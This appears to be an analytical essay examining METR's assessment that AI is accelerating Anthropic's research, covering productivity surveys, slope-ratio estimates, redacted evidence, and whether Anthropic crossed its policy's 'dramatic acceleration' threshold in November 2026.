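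According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but claims that AI replaced them as the main cause during 2026.

The duration of the acceleration is only modest evidence that AI is sustaining it. OpenAI's pace also roughly doubled in 2024 and then stayed at the higher level, at a time when AI agents were too weak to have done much of the research. Evidently, one change of method can speed up progress for a year or more. To make the case properly, METR would need to show which improvements in Anthropic's recent models came from AI's work, and most of its reasoning about that is redacted.

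Some Anthropic researchers also pointed to other causes. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. Another researcher preferred an explanation that the published version redacts and describes only as a factor other than AI.

The direct evidence that AI is helping comes mainly from interviews and surveys. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a worker who finishes a task 12 times as fast doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

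Under the relationship between productivity and pace that Todd used for Mythos Preview, a true 12-fold productivity gain would multiply the pace by about 2.6. METR's figures imply that AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7, which would require a productivity gain of only just under fourfold. The two results are consistent if staff overstate their gains by a factor of three, which is quite plausible.

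Even a fourfold productivity gain would have seemed extraordinary in spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, such a gain would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to give them up and have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The article says it is very unlikely that Mythos Preview was that useful. If METR's 80% is right, Anthropic's newer models may be close to that level half a year later.

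Counts of finished work have the same problem as surveys. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. The company said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since the count measures quantity and not quality.

Staff also told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, and so far very little by working on its own. An assistant that shortens every researcher's work can speed up progress a great deal, so this is consistent with the 80%. But it also means that people still choose the direction of most research, so their time could limit how far the pace can rise. METR found no evidence of this or any other serious limit over the next 12 months. However, its view of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment, and it has little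 confidence in the result.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) explains why the cause of the speedup matters even if everyone accepts that it happened. It divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. If AI caused the speedup, the evidence strengthens the case for the first stage and shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't yet cancelled out the extra labour. If AI didn't cause it, Anthropic got more progress from its efforts than expected, so the last stage must be stronger. Someone who doubts AI's contribution therefore still has some reason to expect faster progress, but less reason to think that AI is already speeding up its own development.

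Mowshowitz treats the redacted evidence as a further reason to believe METR, since METR implies that the full case is stronger than the published one. This is a fair inference about what METR's staff believe, but outsiders can't use it to check whether the staff are right, and the team disagreed internally. But its members had at first expected the opposite, because research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Their change of mind is some evidence for their conclusion, since they weren't trying to confirm what they already thought.

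### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In August, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to mid-July. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

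METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. A leading indicator changes before benchmark scores do, so it can reveal a speedup earlier. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any plausible error in the measurement, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration overall. Even so, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

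By November, METR's newer evidence had strengthened the case that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Cotra compared METR's assessment, which she credits to her colleagues there, with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Her reading is reasonable, but it depends on how one interprets the policy. If we read METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution around 1.9, there is only about a 40% chance that the slope ratio is above 2. Under METR's wider judgment, centred on 2, the chance is close to 50%.

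The policy also requires a comparison with progress without significant AI contributions, and the choice of baseline matters more to this comparison than the error in the slope. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year and the present pace is 30.

| Pace without significant AI contributions | Points a year | Pace needed to cross | Crossed at 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old trend continues | 15 | 30 | Just |
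| METR's 80% is right, and other causes would have raised the pace anyway | 18 | 36 | No |
| Reasoning training alone doubled the pace | 30 | 60 | No |

Cotra's conclusion follows most easily from the first row. If nostalgebraist is right, the last row applies, and Anthropic is only halfway to the threshold. Anthropic's August report partly supports this reading. The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but it also believed that its models were a key reason the faster trends continued. If Anthropic counts the late-2025 pace as progress without significant help from AI, and that pace lasted for the three model generations the policy requires, the threshold is higher than twice the old trend.

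Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded the day METR published. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster too. He didn't say whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, but promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood under the policy.

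On 2 November, Anthropic warned in an amendment to the filing for its stock-market listing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, but it called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November, it declared in another amendment that the threshold had been met.

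The system card and the filing don't necessarily conflict, because the declaration rests on the overall pace and on expected models, so no single model has to show the doubling. Counting expected models also makes sense, because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is already finished. Anthropic admitted in the same series of filings that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

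But the declaration doesn't settle the argument over the slope, because nostalgebraist could accept that Anthropic expects to double its pace and still deny that AI has already doubled it. The expectation is also harder to check than a past trend. As Zinner notes, the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when, and the forecasts METR saw are redacted.

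McCandlish's promised analysis could include some of the missing details, such as the baseline Anthropic used and the date after which it considers AI's contribution significant. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages, where the August risk report was still the latest entry. Anthropic was telling investors that it was still assessing the underlying data and that further reports would follow.
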